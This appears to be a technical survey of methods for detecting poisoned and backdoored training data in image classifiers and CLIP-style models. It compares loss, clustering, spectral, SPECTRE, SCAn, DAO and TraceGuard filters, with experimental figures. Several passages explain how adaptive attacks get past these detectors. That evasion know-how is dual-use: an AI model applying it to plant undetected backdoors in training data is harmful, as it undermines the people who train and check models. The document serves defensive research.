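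The simple version works poorly when poison is rare. If 25 of 50,000 pictures are poisoned, a batch of 128 contains 0.064 of them on average, so in about 15 of every 16 batches the second update acts only on clean pictures. It also works poorly against triggers that take many epochs to learn, because with that much training the model can memorise which pictures were in the trusted set and give all the others a high loss.

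Pan and colleagues therefore added an inner loop to choose the pictures for the second step. They first train an ordinary model on the suspect data. A small network then takes that model's outputs and is trained to output 0 for trusted pictures and 1 for suspect ones. It cannot distinguish clean suspect pictures from trusted ones, so its output is close to 1 mainly for the poison. Only the most suspicious pictures in each batch go on to the second step.

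ASSET sets its threshold without being given the poison rate. It ignores the half of the examples with the highest loss, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest, and removes every example whose loss would be extremely unlikely under that curve. This assumes that at most half of the dataset is poisoned.

With 1,000 unlabelled trusted pictures, ASSET caught 23 of the 25 Narcissus pictures, while the best of seven other filters caught three. ASSET reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%. Across seven attacks, it caught between 91% and 100% of the poisoned pictures. It deleted less than 1% of the clean data for every attack except WaNet, which slightly warps each picture and led ASSET to delete 8%.

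Small differences in recall sometimes had large effects. When the trigger was blended faintly into the whole picture, confusion training caught 98% of the 2,500 poisoned pictures, but the few dozen it missed were enough for the attack to succeed 31% of the time. ASSET caught all 2,500, and the attack succeeded 0.4% of the time.

ASSET also worked when the defender fine-tuned an existing model, with a recall of at least 95% in four tests. Confusion training caught 78% to 95% of the poisoned examples in three of these tests and none in the fourth, where only the last layer was trained. For networks that learn from unlabelled pictures, ASSET's recall was 92% to 97%, while the average recall of each of the five older filters tested was below 26%. Confusion training cannot be used on these networks because it compares the model's predictions with labels.

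Pan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for optimism. If poisoned examples never occur naturally, the clean and poisoned distributions do not overlap, and by a standard result some detector can tell them apart without error. But the result does not provide a way to find that detector from 25 unknown examples. The condition may also fail for a trigger made of ordinary words, since clean text contains them too.

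| Method | Sign of poison | Main assumption | Trusted data | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed loss | High loss | The model fits clean data first | None, but needs an estimate of the poison rate | Triggers already learned; poison close to the clean trend |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Low loss early in training | The trigger is easier to learn than the real task | None | Slow-learned triggers; Narcissus |
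| EPIC | A gradient unlike any other | Effective poison does not form clusters | None | Lower accuracy when training from scratch; clustered poison, in theory |
| Confusion training | Label still predicted after the model unlearns the real classes | The trigger does not depend on natural features | 250 to 2,000 pictures | Narcissus; very high poison rates |
| ASSET | High loss after opposing updates | Trusted pictures resemble the clean data but not the poison | 1,000 pictures | Some clean data lost to WaNet; poison in more than half the data |

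### Poison in the trusted set

Confusion training and ASSET caught the most poison, but both rely on the trusted set being clean. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that many leading defences are sensitive to mistakes in choosing this set. In the extreme case from Han and colleagues' review, a single poisoned picture ruined a detector.

The way these two methods train suggests why a few mistakes could matter so much. Each step uses one trusted batch and one suspect batch. If the batches are the same size, the model sees each of 1,000 trusted pictures 50 times as often as each of 50,000 suspect ones. One trusted picture with the trigger would then appear in training as often as 50 poisoned pictures in the main dataset together, twice as many as Narcissus needs. The poison would start to look clean under both methods. In confusion training, the trusted picture would get random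 labels and extra weight, so the model would learn to ignore the trigger. In ASSET, it would reduce the loss on every other picture with the trigger.

Picking the trusted set at random from the suspect data is therefore risky. If 1% of the data is poisoned, 1,000 random pictures will contain about ten poisoned ones. Even if only 25 pictures in 50,000 are poisoned, a sample of that size has a 40% chance of including at least one.

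*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* proposes a safer way to choose clean data, called Meta-Sift. It assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples, however the attacker made them. This seems least certain for clean-label poison, because a model trained on clean pictures of frogs may well recognise a slightly altered frog. Still, across the attacks and datasets in the paper, Meta-Sift could pick out a clean set of about 5% of the data after two epochs of training. For CIFAR-10 that would be 2,500 pictures, enough for either defence. Selecting a larger set makes mistakes more likely.

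A clean set can still be a poor match for the training data. Pan and colleagues took their trusted pictures from CIFAR-10's test set, which closely resembles its training set. Qi and colleagues suggest that a defender could take and label new photographs, but these might differ from the training data in lighting, subject or background. Clean training pictures unlike any in the trusted set would then be harder to tell from poison. Meta-Sift avoids part of this problem by choosing its clean set from the training data, and existing defences worked at least as well with the examples it chose as with clean examples picked at random.

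## Finding poisoned groups in a network's internal representations

A loss filter uses one number per example. Before a neural network outputs a label, it computes a representation of the example, which is a vector of hundreds or thousands of activations. Several widely used filters train a network on the suspect data, collect the representations of all examples with the same label, and check whether they form one group or two.

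### Why a backdoor can split a class

Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limits. The trained network gives the same label to real speed limit signs and to stop signs with the sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the network recognises the real ones by the features of speed limit signs, and the poisoned ones by the features of stop signs combined with the sticker. The network must also still distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed limit signs, or its accuracy would drop. Its representation of a stop sign with a sticker should therefore be fairly close to those of other stop signs and some way from those of real speed limit signs.

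Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, emphasize the trigger more. A trigger predicts the label very reliably, so training tends to amplify it until it stands out in the representation. An experiment by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, supports this by showing that the trigger alone was enough to produce the target label. They poisoned a traffic-sign classifier, then pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class, and the classifier assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class.

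On either account, clean and poisoned examples with the same label should form separate groups. Researchers call this the latent separability assumption.

The groups are usually much harder to see in the raw data. Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits and divided the images into two groups by their pixels. This put only 59% of the images in the right group, compared with almost 100% when they used activations. Tran and colleagues found no usable signal in the pixels of CIFAR-10.

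### Activation clustering

The method of Chen and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training example, and sort them by class.
3. Reduce each set of activations to about ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions in which the data vary independently of one another.
4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means. This assigns every example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.
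5. Decide whether either cluster consists of poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging them.

The simplest method is to compare the sizes of the two groups in each class. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. This only works if the defender can put a limit on how much of a class the attacker could have poisoned.

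The silhouette score measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the other. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. In later tests reported in *PiDAn* (2022), a threshold of 0.10 caught a little over half of the poisoned classes and wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones.

The most reliable way to check whether a cluster was poisoned was to train a new network without it, then use that network to classify the cluster. The new network should classify real speed limit signs correctly, but because its training data didn't include the sticker as a trigger, it should classify the poisoned pictures as stop signs. The defender divides the number of examples in the cluster that keep their given label by the number that go to the most common other class. If the ratio is below 1, the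 cluster is probably poisoned. In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. This method doesn't require a known poison rate or a trusted set, but retraining for each cluster takes time.

With 10% poison in each class of digits, the clustering put 99.97% of examples in the right group. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews whose trigger was a made-up signature. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, where k-means might have separated the digits instead of the poison. They suspect this is because the network never had to learn the difference between digits that shared a label.

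The poison made up a large share of the target class, between 10% and 33%, or a poison rate ε of 11% to 49% within that class. The triggers were also conspicuous. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues look for a direction in which poison stretches the class. For each class, their filter works as follows:

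1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the representation R(x) of every example in the class.
2. Subtract the class average, R̄.
3. Find v, the direction in which the centred representations vary most.
4. Give each example the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.

After filtering every class this way, the defender trains a new network on the remaining examples. The score is the same as Sever's, but uses representations instead of gradients. The spectral filter is almost the reverse of the subspace filter because it depends on the poison determining the main direction, and the subspace filter misses poison that does this.

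The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. If the limit is 250 per class, the filter removes 375 examples from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7.5% of the data, even if the attacker has poisoned only one class.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the score works. Let p be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation, and σ² the largest variance that either group has in any direction. If

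Δ² ≥ 6σ²/p

then some threshold leaves fewer than a share p of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share p of the poisoned ones below it. Less poison therefore has to lie farther away to be sure of detection.

The reason is that the mixture varies more along the line between the two averages. Take a class with 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned examples, so that p = 250/5,250, or about 4.8%. Each group has a variance of 1 in every direction. Along the line between the averages, the variance of the whole class is

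1 + p(1 − p)Δ²

and in every direction at right angles to it, the variance is still 1. The last column of the table assumes that both groups have bell-shaped distributions, that the filter has found the right direction and that it removes 375 examples.

| Distance Δ | Variance along the line | Poisoned examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.13 | 248 of 250 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 193 of 250 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 47 of 250 |

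At Δ = 5 the filter works well, although the proof requires a distance of at least 11.2. At Δ = 1 it would probably not find the right direction, because in a sample of this size with only ten dimensions, chance alone would typically give some direction a variance of about 1.08, more than the 1.05 that the poison produces.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned pictures to a class of 5,000. The triggers were small coloured shapes or single pixels. Across the eight settings in their main results, the filter missed between 0 and 57 poisoned pictures when 250 had been added, and at most seven when 500 had been added. After retraining, the trigger caused almost no more mistakes than it did in a network trained on clean data.

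The filter missed the most poison when the backdoor was weakest. It left 57 poisoned pictures when the attack had succeeded 74% of the time before filtering, 24 when it had succeeded 83% of the time, and none when it had succeeded at least 97% of the time. This fits the idea that the signal comes from the network amplifying the trigger. Poison that the filter misses may also sometimes do little harm, since the attack that left 57 pictures succeeded only 2% of the time after filtering.

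The spectral filter did much worse against other triggers. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) describes a trigger that changes a picture's frequencies, meaning its pattern of coarse and fine detail. At a stated poison rate of 0.4%, the filter caught 45% of the poison on one network, 33% on another and 6% on a third. On the third network it also removed 7% of the clean examples, so it did no better than chance.

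### Correcting for the natural spread of clean data

The worked example makes the filter's task easier because its clean examples vary equally in all directions. Suppose they also vary in brightness, in a direction unrelated to the trigger, with a variance of 4. Brightness is now the direction of greatest variance, so the filter removes the brightest and darkest pictures and misses the variance of 2.13 caused by the poison.

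One remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. To keep the poison detectable, the defender needs to calculate the scale from the clean examples alone, without knowing which ones are clean. If the defender uses the whole class instead, whitening also shrinks the direction that the poison has stretched. The variance in that direction falls from 2.13 to 1, the same as in every other direction, so the signal disappears.

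Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, use robust statistics, which are estimates that a small share of corrupted data can't change much. Their filter has five steps:

1. Project the representations onto the k directions of greatest variance.
2. Estimate the mean μ̂ and the covariance Σ̂ of the clean examples robustly. The covariance describes how much the data vary in each direction.
3. Whiten every example h with these estimates: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
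4. Score each example by its whitened position, giving more weight to the directions that still vary most.
5. Remove 1.5 times as many examples as the defender believes are poisoned.

The first step is necessary because robust estimation needs a lot of data, and each class had only about 5,000 examples for representations with 4,096 dimensions. If k is too small, the projection may lose the direction that reveals the poison. If k is too large, the estimates become unreliable.

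The score in step 4 is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1))

where Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened data, I is the covariance they would have if every direction varied equally, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, the score is an example's squared distance from the centre divided by k. With a very large α, only the single most stretched direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, which works whether the poison stretches one direction or several.

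To find the target class and a good value of k, the defense runs the filter on each class with many values of k. After each run, it whitens the class again using only the examples that survived and calculates the average score. Removing the right examples should make the poison stand out more, so the defense chooses the class and k with the highest average. This identified the target class for every attack that succeeded more than a third of the time.

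The defender must supply the poison rate within the target class but does not need a trusted set. The next table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 after filtering and retraining. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned image contained only one of the pixels, and the attacker used all three together after training.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures | No filter | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
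|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0.4% | 82% | 0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 0.4% |
| Periodic pattern | 125 | 91% | 92% | 89% | 0% |

With 125 single-pixel pictures, the two older filters made the attack stronger, probably because they removed mostly clean examples. The clustering filter used here was modified to remove a random selection from one cluster, so its results may not be a fair test of the original method.

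The spectral filter failed with 250 pictures poisoned with a single-pixel trigger, although Tran and colleagues had reported good results with that number. The two papers used different pairs of classes and different pixels, so the filter's success may depend a lot on such details. In one clean-label attack, the filter caught all of 250 poisoned pictures but only one of 125. SPECTRE caught every poisoned picture in that attack, whether there were 250, 125 or 62.

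Robust estimation made the largest difference when there was little poison. Of 125 poisoned pictures with two kinds of periodic pattern, whitening with the ordinary covariance caught none and whitening with the robust estimate caught 124. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* proves that, in a simplified setting, a defence using SPECTRE as its filter prevents the model from learning a backdoor.

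### Comparing one class with all the others

Tang and colleagues designed an attack in which the trigger works only on one source class. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures from that class and labels them as the target class, but also adds it to a few pictures from other classes and keeps their correct labels. Because the trigger alone no longer predicts the target label, the network has to combine it with the features of the source class.

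On German traffic signs, this attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on the source class, while the same trigger made the network misclassify 5% to 12% of other signs. The clean and poisoned examples mixed together in a two-dimensional plot of the representations. Activation clustering had to flag 78% of the clean classes to find 95% of the classes poisoned this way, whereas it flagged no clean classes against an ordinary backdoor.

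Their own filter, SCAn, tests whether a class is unusual compared with the others. It assumes that a representation has two parts,

r = μ_t + e

where μ_t is the identity of class t and e is variation that follows the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, μ_t would stand for the person, and e for the pose, lighting and expression. A poisoned class should contain two identities with the same kind of variation around each. SCAn checks for this as follows:

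1. Use a trusted set to estimate S, the covariance of the variation e.
2. For each class in the suspect data, estimate a single identity μ_t.
3. Divide the class into two subgroups at random, estimate an identity for each, and move every example to the subgroup that fits it better. Repeat this until the subgroups stop changing.
4. Calculate how much better two identities fit the class than one:

   J_t = Σ [(r − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_t) − (r − μ_j)ᵀS⁻¹(r − μ_j)]

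   where μ_j is the identity of the subgroup that contains r.
5. Flag the class if J_t is far above the median for all classes.

Both terms in step 4 are squared distances that give less weight to directions in which examples naturally vary a lot. This serves the same purpose as SPECTRE's whitening, but SCAn estimates the natural variation from trusted data across all classes.

When SCAn's threshold was set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, it flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on the traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. SCAn does not need the poison rate as an input. A trusted set equal to 0.3% of the data was enough in one test, and SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the trusted pictures were poisoned. SCAn may tolerate this because it uses the trusted set only to estimate how pictures vary in general.

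The comparison with the median fails if the attacker poisons enough classes. With a trusted set of 1%, SCAn began to miss some of the poisoned classes when eight or more triggers each targeted a different class. Enlarging the trusted set to 18% let it handle 21 target classes out of 43. An attacker who targets more than half of the classes also noticeably damages the model. On a large set of photographs, targeting that many reduced accuracy from 76% to 71% and attack success from 99% to 58%.

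| Filter | Sign of poison | What the defender must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Two distinct clusters in one class | Nothing if it retrains to judge clusters; otherwise a size limit or a score threshold |
| Spectral signatures | An extreme position in the direction of greatest variance | An upper limit on the poison in a class |
| SPECTRE | An extreme position after robust whitening | The poison rate in the target class |
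| SCAn | A class that fits two identities much better than other classes do | A trusted set |

### The four filters under one protocol

Each of these papers chose its own triggers, networks and amounts of poison. *BackdoorBench* (2024), which ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, warns that such differences have led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested all four filters on the same network and dataset. They poisoned 150 of CIFAR-10's pictures, about 0.3% of the training set, and averaged the results over three runs. These are the recall figures for six existing attacks:

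| Attack | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Image blended into the picture | 0% | 54% | 0% | 96% |
| Invisible trigger, different for each picture | 0% | 64% | 92% | 100% |
| Visible trigger, different for each picture | 31% | 88% | 63% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 33% | 94% | 67% | 100% |
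| Trigger for one source class | 33% | 63% | 100% | 100% |

Every filter detected the simple patch. Activation clustering detected little else, which suggests that its near-perfect early results depended on the poison being plentiful and easy to spot. Several of its average detection rates are close to a third, and two of SCAn's are close to two thirds, so these filters may have caught nearly all the poison in some runs and none in others.

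The spectral filter caught about 63% of the poison in both the attack with invisible triggers and the attack on one source class. But after retraining, the invisible-trigger attack succeeded 1% of the time, while the attack on one source class succeeded 96% of the time.

SPECTRE was the best filter by a wide margin, but it had an advantage. It and the spectral filter removed as many examples as they would if they were given the number of poisoned pictures (150), which a real defender would have to guess. When the data contained no poison, the spectral filter removed 15% of all examples and SPECTRE removed 1.5%, while activation clustering and SCAn removed none.

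### Backdoors that mix with clean data

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) presents an attack that hides the trigger during training and uses poisoned pictures that look correctly labelled. For most pairs of classes, the spectral filter found none of the 100 poisoned pictures in a class of 800, even though the researchers specified which class to search. This gave reason to doubt the earlier view of Chen and colleagues, who saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around activation clustering.

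In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri considered an attacker who also controls training. The attacker trains a second network to tell clean from poisoned examples by their representations, and trains the main network to prevent this while still classifying both as the attacker wants. The table shows how the spectral filter performed with and without this extra training.

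| Network and data | Recall, ordinary backdoor | Recall, disguised backdoor | Attack success after filtering the disguised backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 37% | 97% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 53% | 97% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 99% | 32% | 90% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 99% | 46% | 90% |

Even these low figures overstate the filter's performance. The attacker had poisoned 31% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and 46% in the traffic signs. The filter removes 1.5 times that share, so it deletes about 46% of the class in CIFAR-10 and 69% in the traffic signs. Deleting the same number of examples from the class at random would have caught more poison in three of the four cases.

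Activation clustering failed too. Its clustering score, which is 1 for perfect clustering and 0 for random clustering, fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.001 and 0.64. The attacks still succeeded 74% to 96% of the time after the defender removed the cluster with the higher share of poison.

This attack hides poison only in the network the attacker trained. A defender who has the data can train a new network on it and use that network to filter the data. The results for the ordinary backdoor suggest that this should work, because they came from normal training on the same kind of poisoned data.

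The attacks of Qi and colleagues are harder to counter because they need no control over training. Some pictures carry the trigger but keep their correct label, as in the attack on one source class. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later, so the poisoned examples do not cluster together, but the full trigger is still strong enough to work. Qi and colleagues applied these techniques to two of the attacks in their comparison.

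| Filter | Recall, blended image: original | Recall, blended image: adaptive | Recall, patch: original | Recall, patch: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 54% | 13% | 98% | 10% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96% | 7% | 100% | 0% |

After filtering, the adaptive blended attack succeeded 62% to 78% of the time and the adaptive patch attack 93% to 98%. For most of the defences, these rates were about the same as without a filter. A backdoor can therefore work without making poisoned examples separable from clean ones in the network's latent space. The earlier attacks did make them separable, but their designers had mostly not tried to avoid it.

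Both ideas were necessary. For the blended attack, SPECTRE still caught 67% of the poison when the attacker used only the weaker and more varied triggers, and 28% when the attacker used only the correctly labelled pictures. SPECTRE also caught 84% of the poison in an ordinary blended attack with just 50 poisoned pictures, so using less poison was not enough either.

### Replies and newer detectors

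Hiding the poison makes the attack less effective. Without any defence, the adaptive blended attack succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 89% for the original, and adding more correctly labelled pictures reduced its success rate to 57%. The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect with around 1,000 poisoned pictures, because the network still learned a strong signal for the trigger. An attacker therefore has to use enough poison for the attack to work without making it easy to detect.

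The attacks also did not fully hide the poisoned examples. When Qi and colleagues used the true clean and poisoned labels to find the boundary that best separates the two groups' representations, the groups still differed, though much less than before. A better detector might find this difference without the labels. Confusion training, a method from the same researchers, replaces ordinary training with a procedure that forces the two groups apart, and it worked against attacks of this kind.

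Several later detectors measure properties other than each group's position. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes Beatrix, which uses Gram matrices. These record how strongly each pair of activations occurs together, so they can reveal an unusual combination even when each activation looks normal by itself. Like SCAn, Beatrix needs some clean examples. Researchers also continue to adapt the older filters. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models that process code.

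Combining filters may help if they fail on different attacks, but they can also fail on the same one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) merges the scores of the two oldest methods for use on medical images. In a test on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, clustering caught none of it. The spectral score did barely better than chance, ranking a random poisoned example above a random clean one 54.5% of the time. The paper attributes the clustering failure to a rule about the size of the smaller cluster, but does not explain the spectral failure.

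The worked example suggests an explanation. If 10% means a tenth of the whole training set and all the poison carries one label, that class contains about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The variance p(1 − p)Δ² is then near its maximum, so the right direction is easy to find. But the class average lies about halfway between the two groups, and the spectral score measures only the distance from that average, so clean and poisoned examples would get nearly the same scores. Neither cluster would be clearly smaller, either. Both filters assume that poison is a minority in its class, so a large attack could get past them even if the attacker did nothing to hide it.

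*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that backdoor detection cannot be defined without some assumption about the data or the attack, such as latent separability. If a pattern occurred naturally in a class's pictures, nobody could tell it from a trigger using the data alone.

Li and colleagues, who developed the TraceGuard filter, describe the result as an arms race. Some recent detectors in their review measure how densely examples cluster in representation space. Others test whether a label stays the same when the network's features for one example are mixed with those of another. TraceGuard instead searches for traces of the poison's combined influence on training, using encoders that someone else has trained.

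## Filtering image and text pairs before training

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned images rather than images with fixed labels. The pairs usually come from web pages, and nobody reviews most of them. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the original CLIP model trained on about 400 million pairs and that LAION-5B, an open collection for training similar models, has 5.85 billion.

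CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn every picture and caption into vectors of the same length. Training works on a batch of pairs at a time. If picture j has the vector x_j and the captions in the batch have the vectors t_1, t_2 and so on, the loss for that picture is

−log [ exp(sim(x_j, t_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(x_j, t_k)/τ) ]

where sim measures how similar two vectors are and τ is a number that the model learns. The loss falls as the picture moves closer to its own caption and away from the others. A matching term compares each caption with all the pictures. To classify a new picture, a user writes one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption closest to the picture.

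A few false captions can make a model misclassify a picture. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) paired one photograph with several captions that mentioned a class it did not belong to. With three such pairs among three million, the trained model put the photograph in that class 40% of the time. They attribute this to overfitting, since a model that memorises its training pairs will memorise false ones too. The captions need to vary because the model can also reduce its loss by moving a caption's embedding instead of the picture's, and moving one picture's embedding is easier than moving those of many captions. A backdoor needed more poisoned examples, and worked about half the time with 300 pictures that carried a small patch, 0.01% of the dataset.

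### Comparing a picture with its own caption

The obvious filter uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its picture (the CLIPScore) and removes the pairs with the lowest scores. The pairs in LAION-400M have already passed such a filter, but an attacker who takes over a lapsed domain hosting one of the pictures can still replace it afterward.

CLIPScore works well against crude poison. In the TraceGuard experiments, Li and colleagues found that it caught at least 97% of the poison from four attacks, including a simple patch backdoor, while removing at most about 5% of the clean pairs. It caught none of the poison from Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which use plausible-looking pairs to teach a model to mistake one concept for another. Its average recall over 19 attacks was 37%.

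Poison can pass this test without optimisation. An attacker who wants a model to associate a trigger with "banana" can add the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mention bananas, so the captions still fit. An attacker can also design the trigger to move a picture's vector towards the target's description, as *BadCLIP++* (2026) does. CLIPScore detected 26% of that poison.

How well CLIPScore works depends heavily on the details of the attack. Li and colleagues report that it caught 98% of the poison from BadCLIP, an earlier attack, in their main comparison but 2% in a separate experiment, at similar false positive rates. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine attacks in *When Modalities Fail to Tango* and found that catching every poisoned pair with CLIPScore meant removing 46% of the clean ones on average.

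### Pictures with distant neighbours

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, ignore whether the caption fits. They train a CLIP model on the suspect data and look for pictures in unusually empty regions of its representation space. If d(q) is the distance from picture q to its 16th-nearest neighbour, one of their scores is

SLOF(q) = average of d(q)/d(o) over the 16 nearest neighbours o

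A score well above 1 means q is more isolated than its neighbours. A refined version, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data occupy locally.

Pictures with the same trigger all end up close together, which is why a handful of copies could defeat the nearest-neighbour filter. DAO is less vulnerable when poison is rare because it compares each picture only with a random batch of 2,048. Huang and colleagues chose batches to save time. If 0.01% of all pairs are poisoned, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pictures on average, so a poisoned picture is rarely compared with another. When 10% of the data was poisoned, a batch held about 200 poisoned pictures and DAO did little better than chance. Comparing each picture with its 256th neighbour instead of its 16th made DAO almost perfect again.

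The researchers tested DAO against ten attacks on 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, a public set of captioned web pictures. With a ResNet-50 image network, DAO ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one at least 97% of the time. For the patch trigger, a threshold that caught 95% of the poison removed about 220 poisoned pairs and 6,400 clean ones, or 0.28% of the clean pairs. For the clean-label attack, the false positive rate was 11%. DAO was less reliable with a vision transformer as the image network, so the researchers suggest filtering with ResNet-50 and then training whatever model the developer wants.

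Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retraining cut the patch attack's success rate from 100% to 0%. A backdoor with several triggers and several targets still worked 15% of the time, down from 75%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, hardly changed, falling from 17.0% to 16.2% in the patch test.

Scoring the dataset took 15 minutes on four A100 processors, or about one processor-hour. But the defender must first train the CLIP model, which took roughly 100 processor-hours.

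The filter also found problems in CC3M that no researcher had planted. Some high-scoring pictures were notices that an image was no longer available, which helps to explain why deleting 10% of the data did so little harm. Another group was 798 similar pictures, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". Huang and colleagues suspected an accidental backdoor and searched for a pattern that would make a model match other pictures to that caption. They found one that worked 92% of the time on their own model and another that worked 99% of the time on a public model trained on a larger dataset.

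As a check, they ran the same search for "great white shark" and got patterns that worked only 45% and 13% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from one of the cake pictures, while the shark searches started from random noise. The result is still good evidence that the models had learned an unusually strong link to the cake caption.

Results from later tests of DAO differ widely. *BadCLIP++* reports that it caught between 68% and 94% of the poisoned pairs, depending on the attack. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it could catch all of them while removing 8% of the clean pairs on average, but some of these results are inconsistent. For one attack, they report full recall at a 3.3% false positive rate, which implies that DAO ranked poisoned pairs above clean ones at least 96.7% of the time, yet they report 84.5%.

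Li and colleagues got a mean recall of only 7%, and their result for the patch trigger was no better than chance. This may be because the method needs a model that has already learned the trigger. They used 100,000 pairs from CC3M for that attack, and a model trained on so few might not separate the triggered images clearly.

### Poisoned captions that resemble one another

Chen and colleagues propose CASCADE, a filter that also compares pairs with each other. It first picks out the 100 pairs whose captions fit their pictures worst, relative to a captioning model's predictions. It then searches the uncertain pairs for captions similar to those 100, because poisoned captions tend to describe the same target. On CC3M, removing all the poisoned pairs also removed 5.8% of the clean pairs on average, or 11.4% when the attacker disguised the trigger and varied the captions.

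The method bounds the chance of missing a poisoned pair, but the bound assumes that the 100 reference pairs are typical of poisoned pairs. They may not be typical, because CASCADE chose the most obvious cases.

### Why poison has to act together

TraceGuard relies on group evidence throughout. Li and colleagues start from what an attack must achieve. Suppose it succeeds only if the poison raises some measure of the target behaviour by at least κ. They split the rise into contributions from patterns that poisoned examples share, such as a trigger or a false link between two concepts, plus a remainder R for everything their approximation misses. If R is smaller than κ in size, at least one pattern must have a contribution of

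I ≥ (κ − |R|) / (qm)

where q is the poisoned share of the whole corpus and m is the number of patterns. I depends on how common the pattern is among the poisoned examples and how strongly those examples push the model towards the target. The less poison there is, the harder it has to push. For the push to be strong, the examples' effects on the model must add up instead of cancelling out.

A defender cannot measure I before training, because it depends on which examples are poisoned and on a model that has not been trained yet. TraceGuard instead looks for traces in the representations of a public CLIP model. Examples that reinforce the same false link may repeat a phrase or pair pictures of one thing with text about another. But clean captions also repeat phrases, and the public model may not represent the pattern that matters. The inequality is also weaker for an attacker who uses many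 patterns, since each pattern then needs to contribute less.

Li and colleagues tested whether TraceGuard's measurements detect the influence by weakening five attacks without changing the amount of poison. The stronger the attack, the further its poison lay from clean data on these measurements. No single measurement worked well for every attack. At a 5% false positive rate, one caught 90% of the Shadowcast poison and another caught all the Text-Guided Backdoor poison, but none caught more than 28% of the BadCLIP poison.

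### TraceGuard step by step

1. Find each example's ten nearest neighbours among the pictures and, separately, among the texts.
2. Take the ten examples with the most similar pictures and average the similarity between their texts and this example's text. A low value means that similar pictures come with different text. Do the same from text to pictures. Two further measurements compare the picture neighbourhoods with the text neighbourhoods in other ways.
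3. Record how common the example's most frequent short phrase is in the corpus.
4. Delete each phrase in turn and record the largest improvement in the match with the neighbours' texts. If a dog picture has the text "a dog on the grass, best banana", deleting "best banana" makes it more like the texts of other dog pictures.
5. Combine these six measurements into five rankings, and count how many of the five place the example in their top 10%.
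6. Choose the ranking whose top examples also do well in the others, and decide how much of it to treat as suspicious.
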